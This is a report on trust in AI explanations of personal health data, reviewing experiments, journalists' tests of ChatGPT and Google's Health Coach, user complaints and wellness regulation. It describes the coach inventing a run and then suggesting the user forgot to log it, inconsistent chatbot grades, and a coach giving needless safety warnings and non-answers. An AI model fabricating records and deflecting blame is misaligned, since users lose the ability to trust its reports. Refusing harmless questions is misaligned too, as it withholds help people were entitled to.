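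Confidence shown as a number or label is still ambiguous. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI users about a chatbot that displayed its confidence. Some thought a percentage was the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified", and concluded that she wouldn't need to check. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. A label such as "85% confident: stress" for a bad night's sleep would be even harder to interpret, because the user could also think it meant that stress caused 85% of the problem.

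Warren and colleagues tested confidence labels, percentages, sources and other indicators in an experiment with 5,151 people. The indicators slightly changed how people perceived an answer, but this effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. People often find this out in everyday use, for instance when a gardener follows a chatbot's advice and the plant dies. Someone who asks why their heart rate variability fell will usually never learn the answer, so even a small effect could last.

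### Doubtful medical advice

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on over-trust in medical chatbots, which is also open to the most objections. The researchers collected 150 patient questions, with doctors' replies, from HealthTap, an online health service. They had GPT-3, an early language model, answer the same questions, and four physicians rated its answers. The researchers classed 56% of the answers as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy.

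In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten questions with either the doctor's reply or one of the AI's replies, without knowing which. They judged whether each reply was valid and rated it from 1 to 5 on other qualities.

| Rating | Doctor | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
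| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

People called 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid, which is strong evidence that they couldn't reliably spot a doubtful one. They were somewhat sensitive to quality, since they rated the better AI answers higher than the low-accuracy ones on every measure. They also rated the low-accuracy answers higher than the doctors' replies, but the differences weren't statistically significant. In a separate test, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written a reply. They were right about half the time, and their confidence was high whether they were right or wrong.

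However, an answer labeled "low accuracy" wasn't necessarily false. The physicians answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether an answer was accurate, and an answer with three votes of "maybe" and one of "yes" went into the low group. The original raters also appear to have known that an AI wrote the answers. Shekar and colleagues later found that physicians who knew the source rated the AI's answers lower than the doctors' replies, while those who didn't know found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the "low-accuracy" answers may therefore have been more accurate than their label suggests, and the doctors' replies weren't a gold standard.

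The doctors' replies were also hard to read. One, about taping an American football player's fingers, is a long string of hurried, misspelt instructions, while the AI's answer is a tidy paragraph. Participants rated their understanding of the doctors' replies at 3.97 out of 5, compared with 4.48 for the low-accuracy AI answers. There was no significant difference on an automatic readability score, but that score depends on word and sentence length and doesn't measure how well a text is organised. Ease of reading could therefore explain some of the preference for the AI, as in the experiment with coloured text, though Shekar and colleagues didn't test this directly.

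Nobody in the study was asking about their own illness, and participants couldn't ask follow-up questions. The study also used GPT-3, which is now obsolete. Newer models make fewer medical mistakes, which reduces the harm from believing them, but they also write more persuasively. The experiment can't show the net effect of these changes on harm.

### When people trust too little

People also reject correct answers. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants rejected about a third of Theta's correct answers when it gave no explanation or source. Adding an explanation reduced that to about a fifth. A company that removed every explanation to prevent over-trust would therefore lead users to reject more correct answers.

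Steyvers and colleagues found a similar problem when participants answered the multiple-choice questions themselves after seeing the model's choice. Participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. They were right to be suspicious when they overruled it, because the model did unusually badly on those questions, but only 33% of their own answers were correct, compared with 39% of the model's.

The largest medical study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), found that people gained little from using language models that could produce the right answers. In the study, 1,298 people in Britain read scenarios about someone with symptoms. They decided what kind of care the person needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions that might be causing the symptoms. Some used one of three language models,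 and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines or trusted websites.

When given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

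Much of the information was lost at two points. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of their conversations with participants, partly because people left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information, and that the user supplied more later in only seven of those. Second, many people left the relevant condition out of their final answer even though the model had mentioned it.

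This second loss may mostly reflect how hard it was to choose among the models' suggestions, although it looks like under-trust. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were right. Participants did only slightly better, with 38.7% of the conditions in their final lists being right. Someone could ignore a correct suggestion because it appeared beside two wrong ones, without distrusting the chatbot. Participants also listed only 1.33 conditions on average, although the task asked for all the relevant ones and didn't penalise extra guesses.

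Users showed two habits in these conversations that could easily affect health coaching. Some asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which narrowed what the model could suggest. One user justified a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". An AI health coach receives sensor readings without the user typing them in, but it still depends on the user to mention an argument, a new medicine or a heavy dinner.

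Bean and colleagues used models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The study is still a good reason to test health chatbots on real people, because simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants did.

People can also be wary of medical chatbots in general. Warren and colleagues found that people were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator accompanied them. *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test* (2023) reported that laypeople trusted chatbots with lower-risk health questions. This caution is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Shekar and colleagues, in which people called 87% of low-accuracy answers valid. Those participants didn't know that an AI had written the answers, which may partly explain the difference. But labels that the researchers added in another experiment mostly had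 little effect, except that people trusted the high-accuracy AI answers more if they thought a doctor had written them.

General wariness is a poor defence because it makes people doubt correct answers as well as wrong ones. Remedies for over-trust can have the same problem. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more correct answers.

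### Arguments on both sides of a health explanation

Two-sided explanations might help people choose between answers, instead of making them trust every answer more or every answer less. The exam study provides only weak evidence that they work, and one of its examples shows how the method can go wrong. The AI had solved a calculus problem correctly, but the argument against its answer listed mistakes that somebody could make, such as forgetting to halve a number, without showing that the AI had made any of them. The same objection could be raised against any answer, so it shouldn't change anyone's mind.

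Health readings may suit the method better because they do have rival explanations. A chatbot could write that a short night fits the higher glucose peak, but that lunch was also an hour later and the difference is within the sensor's usual error. The user could check the lunch time and the size of the difference. But if the app has no record of lunch, the model may draw rival explanations from general knowledge, leaving the user with two unverified explanations instead of one. The two sides also may not be equally likely, even if they get equal space. If a user drank a bottle of wine before a night of low HRV, the bedroom temperature doesn't need an equally long paragraph.

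### Explanations of people's own readings

None of the experiments in this section tested whether people believe a language model's explanation of their own wearable or CGM data. Participants judged exam answers, trivia, other patients' questions or invented symptoms. The false-feedback experiments concerned people's own bodies but didn't use language models.

The results could differ in either direction for personal health data. People know things about their own day that they can't know about an exam problem, so they may reject an explanation that blames a drink they didn't have. They also care more about the answer. But they may accept a vague cause such as stress as readily as Forer's students accepted their identical profiles.

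Researchers could measure over-trust without knowing the true cause of a reading. Suppose a woman has low heart rate variability after a short night, a late meal and a stressful day, and she gives each a one-in-three chance of being the main cause. The software then picks one of the three at random and explains it in a fluent paragraph, using only facts she already knows. If her belief in that cause rises to 60%, the extra 27 percentage points are over-trust, because a random choice contains no information about her body. The researchers would have to tell her afterwards how the software had chosen. They could also vary the wording, to see whether "may have contributed" reduces the effect, and repeat the test every morning for a month, to see whether people learn to discount the explanations or come to rely on them.

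## Products in use: press tests, complaints, surveys and rules

Outside the laboratory, most of the evidence comes from journalists and dissatisfied customers. It is patchier than experimental evidence, but it concerns real products and people asking about their own health.

### An F for heart health

In January 2026, Washington Post technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler gave ChatGPT's new health feature ten years of data from his Apple Watches, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. He asked for simple scores for his heart health and longevity, and got an F. *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*, his column as it ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that when he questioned the grade, ChatGPT apologised, explained that it came from "device-only data", and offered a more useful score if he connected his medical records. The grade rose to a D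 after he connected them.

Fowler also sent the report to his doctor, who put his risk of a heart attack so low that his insurer probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test to prove the chatbot wrong. The cardiologist Eric Topol, an expert on AI in medicine, called the analysis "baseless". When Fowler repeated the question several times, the grade ranged from F to B. Anthropic's Claude gave him a C, and its grades ranged from C to B− when he repeated the question.

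ChatGPT had Fowler's weight, blood pressure and cholesterol, but based much of its assessment on the watch's estimate of VO2 max, which the watch infers from pulse and pace. Fowler reports that independent researchers found Apple's estimates too low by an average of 13%, so a true value of 40 would read as about 35. Claude gave his VO2 max a D+. ChatGPT also emphasised heart rate variability (HRV), which Topol considered too imprecise to be the main basis for a grade.

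ChatGPT advised Fowler to see his doctor about a "notable increase" in his resting heart rate. When he asked for a chart of the whole decade, he saw big swings whenever he had bought a new watch. He doesn't show that a new watch caused that particular increase, but a change of device is an obvious alternative explanation, and he could spot it only because he remembered when he had changed watches.

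The missing data may help explain the changing grades. Across conversations, ChatGPT lost track of Fowler's age, gender and some recent vital signs, and sometimes left out available blood tests. OpenAI told him it couldn't reproduce the large swings, but that ChatGPT might weigh data sources slightly differently from one conversation to the next. Anthropic replied that chatbots' answers naturally vary and that Claude can give only general context for health data. Both companies said their products don't make clinical assessments. Fowler countered that if a chatbot can't grade heart health, it should decline to, as both chatbots had declined to estimate when he would die.

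### What one man's test can show

ChatGPT's swings between grades are stronger evidence of error than the F alone. The doctors were probably right that the F was wrong, but nobody had measured Fowler's fitness in a laboratory, and medicine has no standard for giving hearts a letter grade. An F and a B can't both be right for the same ten years of data, so ChatGPT was wrong at least once, whatever the state of Fowler's heart. Claude's C and B− could reflect a borderline case, but an F and a B are too far apart for that.

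One person's test can't show how common such swings are. Fowler also doesn't report how many times he asked each chatbot, and more attempts can only widen the range of grades, so his column is weak evidence that Claude was steadier. A better test would have the chatbot grade data from 50 people, ten times each. If one person's grades varied as much as the grades of different people, a grade would give almost no information about that person's heart.

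The test is also old for this kind of product. In January, OpenAI was still admitting people from a waiting list, and it promised more stable answers before the wider release. Both companies have since released newer models, so Fowler's grades can't show how either chatbot would grade the same data today. More consistent answers would not be enough, because a chatbot that relied on the same doubtful estimates could give him an F every time.

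In the same week, Amy Gleason, acting administrator of the US DOGE Service and an adviser to the agency that runs Medicare, told a very different story about her 27-year-old daughter, who has a rare autoimmune disease. A clinical trial had rejected her daughter because her records listed ulcerative colitis. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* reports that the daughter uploaded her records to ChatGPT and asked for another trial. ChatGPT suggested the same trial, on the grounds that she appeared to have a milder form of colitis that the trial did not exclude. It also found an old tonsil biopsy report that recommended checking for autoimmune disease, which Gleason said everyone had missed.

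Both accounts could be accurate, because the tasks were different. Gleason's daughter had many written records, and a doctor can check what ChatGPT found by reading the biopsy report. Fowler had a long series of imprecise numbers and asked for a judgment. Gleason doesn't report that a specialist confirmed the new diagnosis or that the trial admitted her daughter. Her account is a convincing example of ChatGPT finding a buried document, but it isn't evidence that ChatGPT can explain heart-rate data.

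Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, agreed on the same panel that such tools were useful, but expected patients to eventually use something more specific to them than a generic chatbot. Gleason replied that "today is the dumbest these models will ever be", and recommended using them with a clinician.

### The run that never happened

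Google's Health Coach invented a five-mile run in its first report to Will Sattelberg, a reviewer at 9to5Google, according to Android Authority's *Google's AI-powered Health Coach is doing exactly what you feared it would* (2026). The report correctly cited his sleep and the previous day's workout. When he challenged the coach about the run, it admitted making it up but suggested that he might have forgotten to record one. The run stayed on the app's home screen afterwards, according to a passage by Sattelberg quoted in OSnews' *Google's new AI Health Coach started making shit up right away*.

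9to5Google's *Fitbit Air is a near-perfect fitness tracker* (2026), Sattelberg's full review after two weeks, lists more errors. The coach had based a day's advice on the imaginary run. It also failed to recall a weightlifting session it had already discussed, until he sent it a screenshot. The app logged 15 minutes of kickboxing he hadn't done, and the entry took more than a day to remove. He couldn't tell whether the error came from the chatbot or the rest of the app.

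In June, *‘The coach suggested I ditch my dog’* (Blake, 2026) reported fitness advice that users called "unhinged". By August, users were saying that the AI had referred to 5 a.m. runs and house moves that never happened, according to TechRadar's *‘Nonstop lies from the AI’*. One user received an analysis of their exercise form, which they said their Fitbit Inspire could not measure. Another took the tracker off for a couple of hours, and the app recorded the gap as sleep even though it had detected no heartbeat.

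In September, users also complained about food. TechRadar's *‘This is a neverending fight’* quotes a user who said the app greatly overestimated the calories in a serving of eggs, underestimated those in Greek yogurt, and had a food database "full of incorrect nutrition facts".

These errors have different sources, though people call them all hallucinations. The invented run is one, since the coach stated something with no basis in its records. When folding laundry appears as a swim, the software that classifies movement probably made the mistake, and a language model would then be accurately describing a wrong record. Wrong calories for eggs may come from the database. When the coach kept asking one user about a cruise that hadn't happened yet, it was misusing something the user had told it.

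The distinction matters for anyone trying to fix the coach, because a language model that never invented anything could still attribute a bad night to a swim if laundry had been logged as one. Similarly, a user who asks why their weight isn't falling could get an explanation based on food entries that list too many calories for eggs and too few for yogurt.

### What the complaints leave out

Users noticed these errors because they knew what they had done, such as whether they had run five miles that morning. They complained much less about wrong explanations, such as a bad night's sleep wrongly blamed on stress, but that is poor evidence that wrong explanations are rare.

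Suppose a coach mentions 5 invented events and gives 20 wrong causes. If users catch 90% of the invented events and 5% of the wrong causes, they will notice an average of 4.5 invented events and one wrong cause. Anyone who counted complaints would conclude that invented events were the bigger problem, although wrong causes were four times as common. These catch rates are made up, but people are unlikely to detect both kinds of error equally well.

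Engadget's *Fitbit Air review* shows how easily a stated cause can pass without comment. The reviewer did notice when the coach referred to a walk she hadn't taken. The coach attributed the error to her elevated heart rate, but she noticed that this explanation made no sense, because only six minutes had passed since her workout and the tracker needs at least 15 minutes of walking to detect a walk.

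The same review opens with a readiness score of 48 out of 100, which it attributes to a bad night's sleep after a long, stressful day. It isn't clear whether the coach or the reviewer first blamed the stress, but the review states the explanation as fact. It may well be true, but the reviewer, who had carefully checked a walk, had no similar way to check this. She was more sceptical when the coach linked her love of horror films to possible stress, which she found awkward, perhaps because the explanation was less familiar.

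Sattelberg tested his readiness ratings by comparing them with how he felt and performed. He was sluggish on some "high" days and had some of his best workouts on "low" ones. He would like the app to ask how he feels each morning before it gives a score.

### Google's response

Google acknowledged problems quickly but said little publicly about invented workouts. After the launch, its help page carried a notice about heavy demand for support and "a few known bugs". In late May, Google published a long list of planned changes, which appears in Android Authority's *Google reveals massive list of fixes and new features* (2026). The list included shorter messages, a better balance between "positivity and objectivity", and better recall of instructions such as "Stop mentioning…", but it included nothing about invented workouts. TechRadar asked Google about them in August and had received no answer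 when it published its article.

One planned change on the list was to have the coach ask users more often what they wanted before answering. This could improve explanations, because users might also mention something the sensors had missed. Google also wanted fewer "unnecessary non-answers", which could make explanations worse. Reducing them makes sense when the coach refuses a harmless question, and Engadget's reviewer got a safety warning just for telling the coach that she was going to rest. But when someone asks why they slept badly, a non-answer may be the right response, and penalising it encourages guessing.

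In August, Google let users remove the coach's comments from the app's main page. Li's *Google Health 5.06 rolling out to control the Coach in Today tab* explains that the setting keeps activity and sleep summaries, and users can still ask the coach questions. TechRadar's September article overstated the change by describing it as hiding the AI tool completely. The setting is a sensible remedy for people who don't want daily explanations, since they can now get them only by asking.

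An October update dealt with the coach's memory and customisation, among other things, but some users were still dissatisfied at the end of November, according to *Here's Why The Fitbit Air's AI Coach Is The Feature Users Dislike* (Stinson, 2026). Their complaints had partly changed. Stinson describes users who found the insights accurate but unhelpful, and quotes one who was tired of "long walls of text". McNeal reports that Google released further changes to the coach in November. None of the announced changes included a test of whether the causes the coach gives are right.

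### Satisfied users

Complaints can't show how often the coach fails, because people with a grievance are more likely to post. Google (2026) reports feedback from more than 500,000 users during the preview alone. If one in a thousand of them found an invented workout in a given month, that would be more than 500 people, who could post many complaints even though the error was rare.

Reviewers are less biased in this respect, because they agree to test a product before they know whether it will fail. Sattelberg and Engadget's reviewer both came across an invented activity within about two weeks, and both found that the app counted the previous week's workouts towards the current week. Two reviewers are too few to estimate an error rate, and both tested the coach around its launch, but the errors can't have been extremely rare at that time.

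Engadget nevertheless gave the tracker 8.8 out of 10. Its reviewer liked that she could log "the same cup of muesli and milk I had yesterday", and she could also photograph a nutrition label and have the coach record two servings. SlashGear's *FitBit Air Review* called the coach one of the smartest uses of AI its reviewer had seen. In June, Evans (2026) really liked the coach after a week, despite titling the article *I wanted to hate Google Health's new AI Coach chatbot*. Even Sattelberg appreciated a fitness plan that accounted for his poor sleep schedule.

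Most of these benefits don't depend on causal explanations. Similarly, Fowler was unimpressed by ChatGPT's grades but liked using it to plot his data and see how his activity had changed after he had children.

The best example of a useful question comes from Bhatia (2026), *I've used Google Health for 2 months. Here's what I love*. He asked Google Health's coach to compare his sleep over the past month on days with and without exercise. The coach reported slightly better sleep on days without exercise and noted that the difference was very small. A comparison like this is much better than an explanation of a single night.

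It is still weak evidence that exercise affects his sleep. Suppose he exercised on 12 days and rested on 18, and his nightly sleep score has a standard deviation of 8 points. The difference between the two averages would have a standard error of 8 × √(1/12 + 1/18), or about 3 points, so a gap of 2 or 3 points could easily be due to chance. He might also exercise more on workdays, when he has to get up early.

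Bhatia likes the app because it explains "what actually happened and whether I should care", and he doesn't want to dig through graphs himself. Many people must feel the same way. A summary is better for them than a chart they will never open, but they are also the people least likely to notice when the summary is wrong.

Bhatia's main complaint was about the coach's memory. After he once asked whether he could take two supplements together, the coach treated them as part of his nightly routine and mentioned them almost every evening. He found no way to inspect or correct what it had stored. The coach could later wrongly attribute a good or bad night's sleep to this false habit. Bhatia now takes casual health questions to Google's general chatbot, so the specialised coach gets less information about his life.

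### How many people ask, and whom they ask next

In January, OpenAI counted more than 230 million people a week asking ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to Fowler's column, and the number has grown since. But the count covers every kind of health question and doesn't show how many people asked about a reading, believed the answer or acted on it.

In an April 2025 survey of Americans by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, 63% of respondents considered AI-generated health information at least somewhat reliable. That isn't necessarily over-trust, since much general health information from chatbots is right. Respondents may also have been thinking of search summaries, which seldom concern a person's own data, such as their heart rate variability.

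In *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026*, Boxall (2026) reports on a British poll of 2,000 adults. About half wore a device that tracked their health, and 60% had at some point looked at such data without understanding it. More than 60% searched online for an answer, while 28% consulted a medical professional. The poll came from Cromwell Hospital, a private hospital in London that has an interest in more people seeing a doctor. The search figure covers online searches in general, not chatbots specifically, so it can't show how many people acted on an AI explanation without a clinician. The results do show that people want explanations and that most don't look for them in a clinic first.

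People who take their data to a clinic may find that staff don't rely on it. Boxall offered readings from his wearables at several recent doctors' appointments and emergency department visits. The doctors, nurses and paramedics all said much the same thing, that the devices "aren't very reliable", and ordered their own tests. Boxall thinks it was good that the data prompted him to seek care, but the tests found nothing wrong, and he now wonders whether constant monitoring has made him too aware of small changes. This is one man's experience, and another doctor might have been more interested.

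### Reports of harm

Published case reports show that chatbot advice can contribute to serious harm. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months and arrived at hospital with paranoia and other symptoms of bromide poisoning. The doctors never saw his conversation, so they couldn't tell exactly what ChatGPT had advised. A 2024 report describes a man who delayed seeking care for a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain, after ChatGPT offered a less alarming explanation of his symptoms.

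Neither case involved a sensor, and there appears to be no published case report of harm from a chatbot's explanation of a wearable or continuous glucose monitor (CGM) reading. This is mildly reassuring, because with so many users, frequent and dramatic harm would probably have been noticed. But doctors write case reports about injuries they can see and trace to a cause. If a chatbot's explanation delayed a diagnosis by six months, the patient and doctor might never connect the delay with the app.

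Incident databases don't fill the gap. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents that includes the two best-known press stories. OECD's *Google AI Health Coach Fabricates Fitness Data, Undermining Trust* (2026) covers the invented run, and OECD's *ChatGPT Health Delivers Inaccurate and Alarmist Health Assessments from Apple Health Data* covers Fowler's grades. An AI system generated the text of both entries, and the second goes beyond its source. It lists physical injury as a type of harm, although Fowler's column reports none, and refers to inaccurate "diagnoses", when ChatGPT had given him a grade.

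Some harms may be psychological. Fowler "freaked out and went for a run" after his F grade. He came to no harm, but Topol worried that such grades could frighten healthy people or falsely reassure sick ones. Engadget's reviewer, who has a history of disordered eating, showed the coach a photo of herself and said she felt "a bit fat". It answered kindly, then offered to help her track her nutrition for a few days, which she disliked. Google told her that it had worked with clinical experts to test the coach on simulated users with complex health profiles, but such tests can't show how real users will feel.

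### The small print

Companies address much of this risk with disclaimers. Google's coach has a line at the bottom of its chat: "Coach is AI and can make mistakes. Not for medical advice." Boxall quotes a longer notice that limits Google's blood pressure feature to "general wellness and informational purposes". ChatGPT and Claude gave Fowler disclaimers along with detailed assessments of his heart.

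Warnings in the answers themselves have become much less common. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sonali Sharma and colleagues (2025) gave successive generations of models 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, then searched the answers for statements that the AI was no substitute for a professional. The share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3% in 2022 to just under 1% in 2025 for language models, and from 19.6% in 2023 to about 1% in 2025 for models that interpret images.

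The fall is too large to be noise, but it is less clear what it means. The search covered only the answers, and companies may now put the warning elsewhere on the screen. Newer models also make fewer medical mistakes, and a specific reason for doubt helps the reader more than a standard phrase. But a warning outside the answer is lost when the answer is copied into a message or read aloud. In *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Gregory makes a related complaint about the summaries above Google's search results, although Google maintains that these indicate when people should seek expert advice.

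A general disclaimer would be a weak defence even if everyone read it, because it doesn't show users which statements to doubt. Google's coach carries the same disclaimer whether it has just reported a bedtime from the sleep record or attributed a bad night to stress, so users have reason to trust both statements a little less. A useful warning would apply only to the causal claim about stress.

### Wellness or medicine in the United States

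Companies don't need to prove that such explanations are correct before releasing them, mainly because American law separates wellness from medicine according to a product's purpose and risk. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded software for encouraging a healthy lifestyle from the definition of a device, provided that it is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease. The FDA also doesn't enforce device rules against low-risk wellness products, under a policy it revised on 6 January 2026.

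The revision extended this policy to more wearables. The FDA may now treat non-invasive products that estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen, glucose or HRV as wellness products if the results are "intended solely for wellness uses", according to the new wording quoted in the National Law Review. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) says the product must also not pose a safety risk, replace an FDA-authorised device, or prompt or guide medical care.

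Whether the FDA regulates a blood pressure feature as a medical device depends on the product's claims and current policy. In July 2025, the FDA sent WHOOP a warning letter over its Blood Pressure Insights feature, which the agency said needed clearance. The letter cited WHOOP's promise of "medical grade" insights, according to the National Law Review. Six months later, the FDA retreated from that position, according to Blank Rome's *FDA Loosens the Reins on Wearable Tech*. A product can now show blood pressure beside sleep and pulse as a wellness feature if it doesn't refer to a disease, as Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains.

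Glucose is a partial exception. In one example from Covington's summary, a wearable that estimates glucose to show the effects of food counts as a wellness product if its maker warns people with diabetes or prediabetes not to use it. But the FDA doesn't consider a sensor low-risk if it pierces the skin, even with microneedles, so continuous glucose monitors still need clearance when companies sell them for wellness. A glucose coach may therefore explain readings from a sensor that the FDA has reviewed. That review is evidence about the sensor's accuracy, but it doesn't support the coach's explanation that, for example, poor sleep raised a user's glucose.

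Under these rules, a company takes much less legal risk by naming an everyday cause than by naming a disease. "Your HRV fell because you drank wine" concerns lifestyle, and a company can release software that writes it without showing that such explanations are ever right. "Your HRV fell because you have a heart condition" is a diagnosis, and a product intended to make such statements would normally need review. Sorting explanations by potential harm is a reasonable use of a regulator's limited time, since a wrong guess about wine usually does the drinker very little harm. But users can rarely check the everyday explanations that nobody reviews.

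It is less clear how the policy applies to chatbots than to wristbands. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* lists wellness chatbots among the technologies whose legal position had become unclear, and describes the 2026 revision as a partial answer that deals with wearables. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, told Fox News that if ChatGPT or Google is simply providing information, "we're not going to outrun that lion" (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026). He added that the agency would still guard against major safety concerns, and Fowler reports that he drew the line at medical or clinical claims.

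The FDA expects more explanation from developers of software that advises clinicians. In a second guidance document from the same day, summarised by Faegre Drinker (2026), it asks them to provide easy-to-understand information about how the software generates recommendations. A doctor can use that information to judge whether a recommendation makes sense. Someone reading about their own sleep has less training and would benefit at least as much. Faegre Drinker also points out that neither document is law, and that their practical effect may stay unclear until the FDA starts to enforce them.

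### Intended purpose in the European Union

Similarly, under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or predicting disease. The regulation's preamble excludes software intended for lifestyle and well-being. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs assessment by an independent body before sale.

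The Medical Device Coordination Group, made up of member-state representatives, gives detailed advice in its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2019). The European Commission's *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025) announced the current version in June 2025. The guidance isn't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the regulation means. *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), an explanation by the consultancy OpenRegulatory, says the outcome depends almost entirely on what a company claims its software does, not on how the software works. If two AI health coaches ran on the same model and data but only one was sold for detecting heart disease, only that one would be a medical device.

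This approach suits a product whose maker decides in advance what it will display. A chatbot can make statements that its maker never used in promotion, in answer to questions its maker never expected. Google sells its coach for fitness and well-being, but Engadget's reviewer asked it about Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that a cousin had. The coach handled this well, giving general information and no medical advice. Fowler asked ChatGPT only how he was doing, not whether he had heart disease, and it gave him an F. A company can honestly describe its product as a wellness tool, and the product can still give someone what amounts to a medical opinion.

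European advice also recommends that app stores create a prominent "Medical Device" category to separate certified products from wellness apps, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. This would help someone choosing an app to detect an irregular heartbeat, but it would be less useful to someone who already has an AI wellness coach and wants to know whether last night's wine really lowered their heart rate variability.
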